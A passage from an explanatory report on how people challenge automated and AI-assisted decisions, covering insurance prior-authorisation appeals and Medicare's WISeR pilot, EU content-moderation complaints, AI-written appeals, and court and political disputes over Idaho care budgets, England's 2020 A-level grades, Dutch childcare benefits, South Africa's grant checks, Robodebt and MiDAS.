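| Wrong refusals expected in a random 500 that nobody appealed | 46 | 5 |

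The insurer would record 10,000 refusals, 190 appeals and 89 reversals in both cases. The real Medicare Advantage figures for 2024 also don't show how many refusals were wrong. Appeals could have corrected anywhere from 9 per cent of the errors, if all 4.1 million refusals were wrong, to all of them, if the only wrong refusals were the roughly 380,000 that insurers reversed.

Ranking services by overturn rate can also be misleading. In 2022, traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, required prior authorisation for only three groups of services. The last column is the product of the two rates KFF reports.

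| Service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Appeals over equipment succeeded most often, but they reversed the smallest share of refusals. On its own, the success rate in the middle column would wrongly suggest that patients who needed a wheelchair had the best protection.

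An overturn rate also depends on what happens before and during the review. A refusal may have been reasonable at the time because the doctor left out a document that was later supplied on appeal. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid or marketplace plans. KFF notes that the health department's inspector general has suggested this could make Medicare Advantage plans look harder at appeals, which may help explain why they reverse a larger share of refusals than the other plans do. In 2025 Centene reversed more than 90 per cent of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 per cent. The gap may be because Centene refuses more carelessly, reviews appeals more generously, or both.

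Someone has to re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed to distinguish the two invented cases. Of the 9,810 unappealed refusals, 900 would be wrong in the first case and 100 in the second. In a sample of 500, a perfect reviewer would find about 46 errors in the first case and about 5 in the second, a difference far too large to be chance. At half an hour per refusal, the review would take 250 hours.

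Reviewers make mistakes, and these distort the estimate most when wrong refusals are rare. If the reviewers judged 5 per cent of correct refusals to be wrong, they would report about 30 errors in the sample instead of 5. The insurer would then estimate its correction rate at about 12 per cent when the true rate was 40 per cent. Requiring two reviewers to reach the same conclusion separately would remove most of these false alarms. The reviewers would also need to phone some of the patients, because a reviewer who sees only the insurer's file would miss an error like the false default in Ruth's file. The reversed cases need checking as well, since the files don't show which nine of the 89 reversals were mistakes.

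The inspector general did something close to this in a 2022 report, although it sampled from all refusals, appealed or not. Its reviewers examined 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and judged that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals and won a little over eight in ten of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 6 per cent of all refusals. If every reversal corrected an error, appeals fixed about half the errors. The true share was probably lower, because some reversals will have followed new paperwork. The estimate is rough, since it combines a small sample with figures for the whole market, but it is much more informative than the overturn rate alone.

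### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare extended prior authorisation in January 2026 with a pilot in six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. Private companies use AI to help assess requests for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. The pilot applies to treatment from 15 January onwards, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. There seems to be no public count yet of WISeR appeals or of how many succeed.

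The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. EFF (2026) reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, about 62 per cent of requests won approval at first and 84 per cent after a physician had reviewed the others, according to a Washington Post report cited in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, or 58 per cent. Appeal records would not include these reversals, because they came before the final decision. The approval rates cover only Texas over a short period.

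AI's role is better documented here than in Medicare Advantage, but mostly for approvals. The head of Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that its software immediately approves 88 per cent of cases where the clinical data support approval. CMS requires a human clinician to review every refusal. How much the software influences that clinician is unknown, and EFF says little is known about the systems at all. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the refusal cited numbness. Doctors suspect AI errors in such cases, though a hurried person could also have misread the notes. Humata's head says he hasn't heard of any errors of this kind.

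According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an appeal is available only if the provider performs the treatment anyway and then submits a claim. If a clinic can't risk going unpaid, it will cancel the procedure or send a revised request, and the patient will have no decision to appeal. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drives two and a half hours each way for an injection in his spine. He had to make an extra trip because of the new process, and he skipped another appointment that was only for a form. He told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas in future, which would remove him from the programme's figures even though no one had refused him.

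The researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett tried to measure the drop in care by comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot's launch. Monthly visits for the spinal injections fell by 15 per cent relative to the trend elsewhere, and visits for the other services by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash says they can't yet tell whether that care was wasteful or necessary. If most of it was wasteful, the programme is working as CMS intended. Appeals won't settle the question, because nobody can appeal over treatment that never took place.

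Some patients and doctors may never have received a usable decision. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS told Zyter, the Arizona contractor, in February that it had learned no decision letters had gone out, and told Virtix in March that some letters were blank or incomplete. Zyter blamed technical problems, which it said had not affected its clinical reviews. Hanson adds that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. Washington hospitals complain that refusals lack clear reasons and that appeals take up more of their time, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office.

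The contractors earn a share of what Medicare saves, and they lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That penalty is weak when few wrong refusals are corrected. At the 8 per cent correction rate in the invented example, a contractor that wrongly refused 100 requests would lose its payment for eight of them and keep it for the other 92. CMS also cuts payments to contractors with poor quality scores, but only by 5 to 10 per cent, according to EFF.

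Next year's figures may be hard to compare with this year's. Since June 2026, providers with an approval rate of at least 80 per cent have received a one-year exemption from the process, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). The remaining requests will come from providers with weaker records, so the approval rate could fall even if reviewers apply the same standard.

### Complaints to online platforms

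Europe has better information on automation in one field, online content moderation. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means to find the content and whether it used them to make the decision. All but the smallest online platforms also send these statements to a public database, which receives billions a year. The platforms fill in the entries themselves, so outsiders can't easily check them.

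Users can complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly the first two years of the system, and platforms reversed nearly 30 per cent of them. That is close to 50 million reversals, far more than American insurers make, though restoring a deleted comment usually matters less than approving an operation. Users still challenge only a very small share of the billions of decisions platforms make. Many of those decisions concern spam or duplicate adverts that nobody would defend, so a low appeal rate is much less worrying here than in health care.

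The database records AI's part in each decision, but it doesn't link the statement of reasons to the outcome of any complaint by the user. So nobody can use it to work out whether complaints succeed more often against automated decisions than against human ones.

Users can also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. These disputes are very few compared with 165 million complaints, and we can learn little from them about ordinary moderation decisions.

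One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, found for the user in about three-quarters of its early decisions. But a large share of these were default decisions, which it makes when a platform doesn't supply the content in dispute. Suppose a body decides 100 cases, the platform doesn't supply the content in 50 of them, and the body finds an error in 25 of the rest. Users win 75 cases, but the body found an error in only 25. Default wins are a sensible way to stop a platform from blocking a case by staying silent, but they aren't evidence about the quality of its moderation. Winning also doesn't guarantee a remedy, because the bodies' decisions don't bind the platforms.

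The largest platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, broken down by official EU language. These indicators could be more useful than any of the rates above. If a platform calculated them by rechecking a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody disputed, they would provide the evidence that American insurers' appeal figures lack. How useful they are depends on how the platform draws the sample and who checks it.

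### Who appeals

The published insurance figures count appeals by company and sometimes by service, but not by the patient's income, language or disability. The closest data come from a 2023 KFF survey, which found that only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Forty per cent of those surveyed believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51 per cent weren't sure and 9 per cent thought they had no such right.

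KFF reports that 58 per cent of people on Medicare knew of the right to appeal, compared with 45 per cent on Medicaid and 34 per cent with marketplace insurance. Medicaid serves people on low incomes, so the poorest group was not the least informed. Some people who know of the right still don't appeal, because it takes effort or because they expect to lose.

Whether a refusal is appealed may depend on who stands to lose money. People appealed 19.6 per cent of Medicare's ambulance refusals but only 1.5 per cent of its refusals for equipment. This may be because an ambulance company has a lot of income at stake when Medicare refuses a patient who needs regular transport, such as a dialysis patient who makes several trips a week. Patients whose doctor or supplier has no time to appeal are in a weaker position, whatever their own income.

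Hoagland, Yu and Horný (2024), in *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, found that American insurers denied preventive-care claims more often for patients with lower incomes and for patients from ethnic minorities. If these patients also appeal less often, appeals would widen the gap, a risk raised in the Psyche essay. An overturn rate wouldn't show this. Suppose insurers wrongly refuse 1,000 rich patients and 1,000 poor ones, and 150 of the rich and 50 of the poor appeal. If both groups win 80 per cent of their appeals, reviewers would seem to treat them equally, but 12 per cent of the rich patients would get their treatment and only 4 per cent of the poor ones.

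Insurers could easily count appeals and reversals separately by members' preferred language and by whether Medicare patients also qualify for Medicaid, since they often have this information. Automatic referral to a second stage, as in Medicare Advantage, helps people who don't know that stage exists, but somebody still has to file the first appeal.

### Appeals written by AI

A language model can turn a refusal letter and some medical notes into a respectable appeal in a few minutes, which should help people who find the paperwork too much. The official insurance figures don't record who or what wrote an appeal, so the best evidence on use comes from a neighbouring field, complaints about banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, passes customers' complaints to their banks and publishes many of them. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted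 Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated from patterns in the wording that a language model had helped to write about 18 per cent of the complaint text by late 2024. The method can't reliably identify which individual complaints a model helped to write.

*The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2024) examined more than a million complaints to the same regulator and found that those probably written with a language model were more likely to win some relief from the company. People who use such tools may also have better cases or be more persistent, but controlled experiments in the same study supported the idea that the improved writing itself helps. A bank that pays out because a letter is clearer may be correcting an error it would otherwise have missed, or it may only be rewarding good writing.

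Evidence from insurance is more limited. Claimable, a company that charges about $40 for an AI-written appeal, has claimed a success rate of around 80 per cent. Medicare Advantage plans reversed denials in about the same share of all appeals in 2024, however they were written, while marketplace insurers reversed only about a third of the denials that people appealed. Nobody can say how much the software improved customers' chances without knowing which insurers and treatments their appeals involved. An insurer or a patient group could measure this by offering the tool to a random half of the people who receive a denial, then counting how many in each half appealed and won.

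Nobody appears to have measured how these letters affect reviewers' workload. Appeals under WISeR are rising, but KFF Health News attributes this to the larger number of refusals and gives no counts. Suppose a free tool triples the appeals against the invented insurer's 1,000 wrong refusals, from 100 to 300, and raises those against its correct refusals tenfold, from 90 to 900. Reviewers now have 1,200 cases instead of 190. If they remain as accurate as before, they reverse 240 wrong refusals and 90 correct ones. The correction rate rises from 8 to 24 per cent, but the overturn rate falls from 47 to 28 per cent, and the insurer might complain about the number of hopeless appeals.

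Overworked reviewers would probably be less accurate, but their accuracy could fall a long way before patients as a group lost out. They would correct fewer than the original 80 errors only if they recognised fewer than 27 per cent of the wrong refusals they reviewed, down from 80 per cent. Delay may be the bigger danger, since a patient who wins after eight months may no longer benefit from the treatment. A language model can also invent a medical study or misstate a patient's history, and a reviewer who has caught a few such mistakes may start to distrust accurate letters.

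An insurer facing six times as many appeals would be tempted to automate the reviews as well. Subsidiaries of UnitedHealth have filed patents for technology that could write prior authorisation requests, rule on them, appeal the refusals and review the appeals, according to the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*. The group, which campaigns against such uses of AI, accepts that a patent doesn't prove the technology is in use. Automated review could help if it approved the obvious cases and left the rest to people. It would be much riskier if it could also reject appeals, because a system that overlooked a fact in the first request could overlook it again.

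## Four systems that affected people challenged, step by step

Appeal records show how often people win, but not how a dispute over one decision leads an agency to change its system. Learning that requires following a single case through its letters, hearings and court orders. Disabled adults in Idaho, school-leavers in England, parents in the Netherlands and grant applicants in South Africa challenged systems that had made decisions about thousands of people. The shortest dispute took four days, and the longest has lasted more than fourteen years.

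### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for disabled adults to live at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor records what help a person needs, and a spreadsheet turns the answers into a budget. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho described how the spreadsheet set one woman's budget for 2011–12. It started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments. For help with using the toilet, the assessor could choose "independent", "supervision", "assistance" or "total support". One wrong choice could therefore leave someone with less care, as it did in Nora's case.

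About 3,600 people were in the programme. Some of their budgets fell sharply after the state's health department revised the formula in 2011. Their lawyer gave examples to the US Senate in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023). Matthew S.'s budget fell from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence if his services were reduced. Christie Mathwig, who needed help to leave her rural home in an emergency, lost 21 per cent of her budget and stood to lose her round-the-clock care.

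The letters gave no reason for the cuts, and the state had never told people that it used an automated system. When Eppink wrote to ask how it worked, the department's lawyers replied that it was a trade secret. He sued in 2012, and within weeks the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. Eppink recalled in an interview (Stanley, 2017, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*) that the judge said cutting someone's care for a secret reason plainly violated due process. The state had been withholding formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel file.

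Until then, the families could argue only that the letters explained nothing, but now they could also argue that the budgets were arbitrary. That is a separate breach of due process, and better letters would not fix it. The department had started with 3,512 people's records to build the formula. It discarded 1,300 as plainly wrong and lost many more because identity numbers matched nobody or payments were missing. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The software used only 733 records, about one in five. The judge put the loss at 66 per cent, which seems to leave out the first 1,300. Eppink asked one official after another to explain the cuts, and each said that a colleague would know.

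The department answered that 733 records were enough for a statistically sound result, and that the average person spent less than their budget. The judge replied that a satisfactory average did not help people whose own budgets were too low. The department itself estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little. Before the department abolished an early stage of human review, reviewers raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, though these were presumably the ones that looked most doubtful. The department had also stopped testing the formula during the lawsuit, on legal advice.

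In an earlier ruling, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2014), the court recorded that 10 to 15 per cent of people in the programme challenged their budgets, far more than the share of American patients who appeal against a denied insurance claim. But the hearing officer could only send a case back, not change the budget. Managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. The department also kept the scored assessment booklet out of hearings because its publisher held the copyright. Some 859 people had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. When Eppink's side asked a programme manager how the department made sure that people without help could appeal, she said she was not aware that it did anything.

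In 2016 the judge ruled that both the formula and the appeals process violated due process, and told the two sides to agree on a replacement. In the settlement he approved in January 2017, the department promised a new formula, a written definition of "health and safety", and trained, paid helpers for people who appeal. Until the new formula is ready, everyone keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This temporary protection has probably helped the families more than anything else they won. *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*, a statement from the ACLU, which represented them, put the restored care at about $30 million a year. Reaching the settlement took more than 2,000 hours of legal work and over $40,000 in expert fees.

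The department still has no new formula. The two sides hoped to have it by 2019, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022. The department chose another commercial assessment, whose publisher refused to let people in the programme see the assessors' manual, although it sold copies for $130. The two sides argued over this in court in spring 2023, and the publisher pulled out of Idaho before the judge ruled, Eppink told the Senate. That August the judge ruled that the state could not make budget decisions with a secret manual, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

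In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the judge held the department in contempt of court for missing the deadline. The department had argued that a condition on federal pandemic funding would have forced it to run the old and new assessments side by side, and that it could not have foreseen the dispute over the manual. The judge accepted the second argument because a working group that included the families' own lawyers had examined the assessment without raising the problem. He called the decision close, but said the department should have asked for more time instead of delaying on its own. As a sanction, he ordered it to pay the families' lawyers for a year of monitoring.

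By January 2026 the state was still looking for a new model and was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). Lawmakers then cut what the state pays providers of home support by $21.8 million a year from July. News From The States reports that some lawmakers justified the cut by saying earlier pay rises had been meant to go with the budget tool that never came. One provider warned that the cuts could force other providers to close. A person's budget could therefore stay at its 2011 level while the services it is meant to buy become harder to find.

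### England's A-level grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Teachers instead estimated a grade for each student taking A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, and ranked the students within each grade. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the estimates to be too generous. For larger classes, it used a formula to decide what share of a school's students could get each grade:

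share of students given the grade = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's recent students who got that grade in the subject. *q* is the share of this year's class expected to get it, based on their earlier exam results and national patterns, and *p* is the equivalent expected share for the school's previous classes. *r* is the proportion of this year's class with earlier results on record.

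Suppose 10 per cent of a school's recent history students got an A, although their earlier results predicted 20 per cent. This year's class is stronger, and its earlier results predict 30 per cent. Every student has earlier results on record, so the formula adds the full difference between the two predictions to the school's past rate, which gives 10 + (30 − 20) = 20 per cent. In a class of 25, the five students the teacher ranked highest get an A. If the teacher had estimated ten As, the students ranked sixth to tenth get a lower grade than the teacher estimated, however good their work was.

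Ofqual accepted the teachers' estimates for classes of five or fewer and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15, because the statistics are unreliable for small groups. The rule was mathematically reasonable, but it favoured private schools, which teach more small classes. According to Ofqual's figures, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges.

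On 13 August students learned that Ofqual had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' estimates, or about 280,000 grades. Students could not appeal directly. A school could appeal for them, but mainly on the ground that someone had used the wrong data, and a student ranked sixth in a class allowed five As had no such error to cite. Ministers promised appeals based on mock exams. Ofqual published rules for these appeals that Saturday and withdrew them the same evening, while universities were already filling places.

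Students protested outside the education department, and lawyers threatened to sue. They objected to grading people by their school's past results, so they did not have to prove that any particular grade was wrong. Scotland's government had already restored about 124,000 grades on 11 August after a similar dispute. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, Ofqual and the government announced that students in England would get their teachers' estimates, or the formula's grade if it was higher. Pi and colleagues cite this as a case in which students forced the withdrawal of an algorithm.

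Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that September that the regulator had first advised the government to hold socially distanced exams. Ministers had instead asked for grades in line with earlier years. Ofqual was right that the estimates were generous. Once the estimates replaced the formula's results, about 38 per cent of grades were A or above, compared with 25 per cent the year before. Because students hadn't sat exams, nobody can say how many grades the reversal corrected and how many it inflated. The reversal also came too late for some students, who had to wait a year for the university place they had lost. When the government cancelled exams again in 2021, the education secretary said he would trust teachers rather than algorithms.

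### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the exact amount later. From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and that officials had also used nationality when they searched for organised fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who examined an application had no information about why it had scored highly.

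A high score did the most damage when combined with a rule that let the tax office reclaim the whole benefit if parents could not document part of what they had paid. A mother who had received €9,000 towards a €10,000 bill and couldn't prove she had paid the other €1,000 might have to repay all €9,000. The office also accused many parents of deliberate or gross misconduct, which usually meant they couldn't repay in affordable instalments, and some parents lost their homes.

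Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered, and the number later grew. Not all these cases can be attributed to the model. The tax office pursued many families because they had used a childminding agency it was investigating, and nobody seems to have established how many came under suspicion because of a score.

Parents knew they owed money, but not that a model had scored them or that their nationality had been a factor. Their objections went back to the tax office, which could take years to answer. Parents who went to court generally lost, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted that the law required full repayment. Some parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text.

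One lawyer could see many cases at once, which helped the families challenge the decisions. Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran a childminding agency in Eindhoven, noticed in 2014 that the tax office had stopped the benefits of hundreds of the agency's clients. The National Ombudsman took up the families' complaints and concluded in 2017 that the office had treated 232 families unfairly and should compensate them. The same year, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, reached much the same conclusion in a memo. Her managers did not act on the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020.

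Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL began reporting on the families in 2018. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents that ministers were slow to provide. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which held ministers and officials responsible. It also criticised parliament for passing such a rigid law and the courts for upholding it. The government resigned the following month.

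Before that, officials had argued that the law left them no choice and that the Council of State agreed. They had also been under pressure to be strict since 2013, when it emerged that a criminal gang had claimed benefits for Bulgarians who did not live in the country. The tax office justified its use of nationality data by saying it had to know whether foreign applicants were entitled to the benefit. This explains why it would check someone's residence status, but the AP pointed out that the tax office did not need to keep records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

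The tax office stopped using the model, and a change in the law let officials reclaim a proportionate amount. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had accepted around 40,000 of them as victims. The flat sum got money to people quickly, but it was far too little for those who had lost a house or a business, and many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. A plan to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents no longer run up these debts, has been delayed until 2029.

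### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with almost no income. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, to some 8 million people. The social security agency, SASSA, compares each application with government databases of people who have other income. Since 2022 it has also checked applicants' bank accounts every month.

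Both checks can lead SASSA to wrongly treat a poor person as having an income. AllAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* reports that SASSA rejected 2.1 million early applications because the applicants appeared in the unemployment insurance database. SASSA later said that up to 85 per cent of these rejections, or nearly 1.8 million, may have been wrong. The bank check does not show what a deposit was for. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) describes a hypothetical unemployed person whose relatives send money for an aunt's funeral. The money is gone within a week, but SASSA refuses the grant because the money passed through the account.

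The social development department said it introduced the bank check to stay within its budget of R44 billion for 10.5 million people. Only 5.2 million people qualified at first, when the limit was R350 a month and a single gift from a relative could disqualify someone. In August 2022 the government raised the limit to R624, and by October it was paying about 7.5 million people a month.

The rules allowed only online applications, so people without a smartphone, data or digital skills struggled to apply. Anyone SASSA refused also had to appeal online, according to Gaffley, a legal scholar. Roberts (2026) reports that the groups that later sued told the court that the databases had a 33 per cent error rate and that 99 per cent of appeals failed. If the databases were wrong anywhere near that often, correct refusals probably don't explain why so few appeals succeeded.

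In July 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations themselves, so nobody had to prove what a particular deposit was for. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the North Gauteng High Court ruled in their favour. It struck down several of the regulations, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks, Gaffley writes. It also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to increase both the grant and the income limit over time.

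The government appealed. It told the Supreme Court of Appeal that obeying the order could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. It also defended the kiosks and other help it offers people who can't apply online. The Treasury also says the High Court wrongly treated the grant as a general measure against poverty, according to GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury*. The groups replied that the government was deliberately using administrative barriers to keep spending low.

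Wrong database entries are a poor way to ration the budget, though it may well be too small for everyone who is eligible. A lower income limit would direct the money to the poorest applicants, whereas an outdated employment record can exclude someone who has nothing. Voters could also see a lower limit and object to it.

The appeal court heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. South African law normally suspends an order during an appeal, so the groups that won in January 2025 have not yet got the changes they asked for. The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but the Treasury has insisted that plans for a permanent replacement wait for the judgment.

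### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two other cases suggest that individual objections seldom stop a faulty system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, divided people's annual earnings evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then honestly claimed benefits would seem to have hidden A$500 a fortnight. Ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money and that officials had used averaging for years. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that averaging could not prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. According to the court that approved the 2021 settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about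 A$751 million of it. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Michigan's MiDAS software, which falsely accused people of unemployment fraud, often sent its questions to online accounts that claimants no longer checked. The state stopped letting it decide fraud cases alone in 2015, the year the first lawsuits began. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* says that 93 per cent of MiDAS's fraud flags were wrong. That matches the state agency's first review, which covered 22,427 cases. The lower figure given earlier comes from a later, larger review. The agency refunded about $21 million. In court it argued that the claimants had sued too late and could not claim damages from the state, but it settled for another $20 million in 2022.

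### What one case can show about causes

Following a case closely can show that one step depended on another. The Idaho judge relied on the discarded records and the way the formula worked, and the families could not have presented that evidence without the disclosure order, so disclosure was probably necessary for that ruling. Disclosure isn't necessary for every successful challenge, since the English students' main complaint needed no technical evidence.

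A single case can also disprove a general claim. The Australian government lost on the central legal question in 2017 but kept applying its rule, so losing an appeal doesn't always make an agency correct its rule. The Dutch families found the same year that a critical report from an ombudsman isn't always enough either.

It is much harder to say which of several pressures changed a government's mind. Within a few days, ministers in England faced protests, threats of legal action and unhappy MPs from their own party. They also knew that Scottish students now had their teachers' grades and were competing for the same university places. Any of these might have been enough alone. The protesters and the lawyers would probably give different explanations.

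The effect of a technical change can be just as uncertain. When South Africa introduced the bank check in 2022, it also made everyone apply again, so some of the people missing from the 5.2 million may not have reapplied. The number rose to 7.5 million after the government raised the income limit, but by then people had also had more time to apply.

In the Netherlands, the ombudsman's 2017 findings did not lead to general compensation, but similar findings did after journalists and members of parliament had pursued the story. Publicity is therefore a plausible cause of the compensation. But the Council of State also changed its interpretation of the law in 2019, which removed the government's best defence, and we can't tell from this case whether compensation would have followed without that change.

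Luck matters too. Eppink told the Senate that his clients happened to reach him when he had time, and that he was naive enough to ask how the state had calculated their budgets. Another state could have used an equally bad spreadsheet for years without anyone asking, leaving no court record to study.

Internal documents can rule out some explanations. Palmen's memo shows that the tax office's managers had a clear warning in 2017, so ignorance can't excuse the delay after that. Records of the British government's meetings between 13 and 17 August 2020 might show whether ministers were more worried about the protests, the lawyers or the Scottish grades, if they gave their real reasons there.

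## Comparisons across many disputes: what helps and what blocks

When English students objected to their A-level results, ministers had teachers' estimates ready as a replacement, whereas Idaho's health department had no replacement for its budget formula when disabled adults challenged it. That may be why the students got a remedy much sooner, but the two disputes differ in too many other ways to tell. By comparing dozens of disputes, researchers can check whether people generally get a remedy sooner when a replacement is ready.

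### Forty-three disputes

Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", and got 296 results. They also used news coverage and two academic collections, one of them the 40 cases in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024). Removing duplicates across all sources left 87 candidates. They kept only disputes with explicit demands on an identifiable body and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new, which gave them a final set of 43.

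One researcher coded every case, recording who challenged whom, over what, how the institution responded and how the dispute ended. Two colleagues then each coded half the cases. They disagreed with the first coder on 12, mostly because they had found sources the first coder had missed, and the three settled those cases together. The procedure was careful, but the disagreements suggest that the results depend a good deal on how thoroughly coders search for sources.

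The researchers classed only 15 of the 43 cases as bias and allocation, the category that covers most of the disputes over care, benefits, grades and jobs. The rest include harmful chatbots, copyright claims, a data centre in Missouri and a hunger strike against the AI company Anthropic. A pattern across all 43 may therefore not hold for cases like Nora's.

Pi and colleagues identify four kinds of challenger: affected individuals, public-interest groups, professional and labour groups, and regulators. Regulators count as challengers when they lack the power to compel an institution and have to put pressure on it as the other challengers do. Professional and labour groups often act before anyone has suffered harm. In 2018, for example, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the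 contract.

Institutions responded in six ways.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about a fare, was a separate legal entity |
| Deny or play down the harm | Cruise, a robotaxi company, at first left out of its reports to California regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restrict the ways to challenge | Arkansas argued that people whose home-care hours it had cut must exhaust its own appeals before going to court |
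| Justify the algorithm | Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work", and not the facial recognition software, for the false arrest of a pregnant woman |
| Avoid scrutiny | A developer's non-disclosure agreements stopped elected officials in Peculiar, Missouri, from telling residents about a planned data centre |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse workers, and kept up the monitoring meanwhile |

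Some of these defences failed. A tribunal made Air Canada compensate the customer, and the Arkansas Supreme Court rejected the state's argument. But as Pi and colleagues point out, even a failed denial takes up the challenger's time and money. A defence can fit one of these categories without being made in bad faith. A deployer that defended an accurate tool with good evidence would also be "justifying the algorithm", and the researchers accept that blaming a human operator is sometimes fair.

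### How the disputes ended

Pi and colleagues sort the outcomes of 43 disputes into four levels. By their coding, individuals got money or had their old position restored in 7 disputes, the institution repaired or withdrew the system in 21, and a law, policy or service changed in 15. Many disputes appear at more than one level. The fourth level is for disputes that achieved little or remain unresolved, and 13 disputes had produced none of the first three results.

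A remedy for individuals doesn't guarantee a change to the system, or vice versa. Character.AI, a chatbot company, announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for under-18s, although the families suing it had not yet won anything. For a time, Arkansas granted back pay but resisted an audit of its algorithm.

The researchers identify five factors that seemed to decide how far a challenge got. People did better when they could trace a definite harm to a particular institution, and when they had allies and publicity. Institutions gave way more readily when doing so demanded little of them or they had an alternative ready. Challengers also needed a forum with the power to enforce the result. The fifth factor is how challengers framed the dispute. Houston's teachers and Idaho's disabled adults complained of unfair procedure, so the institutions could not answer them just by saying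 their formulas were accurate.

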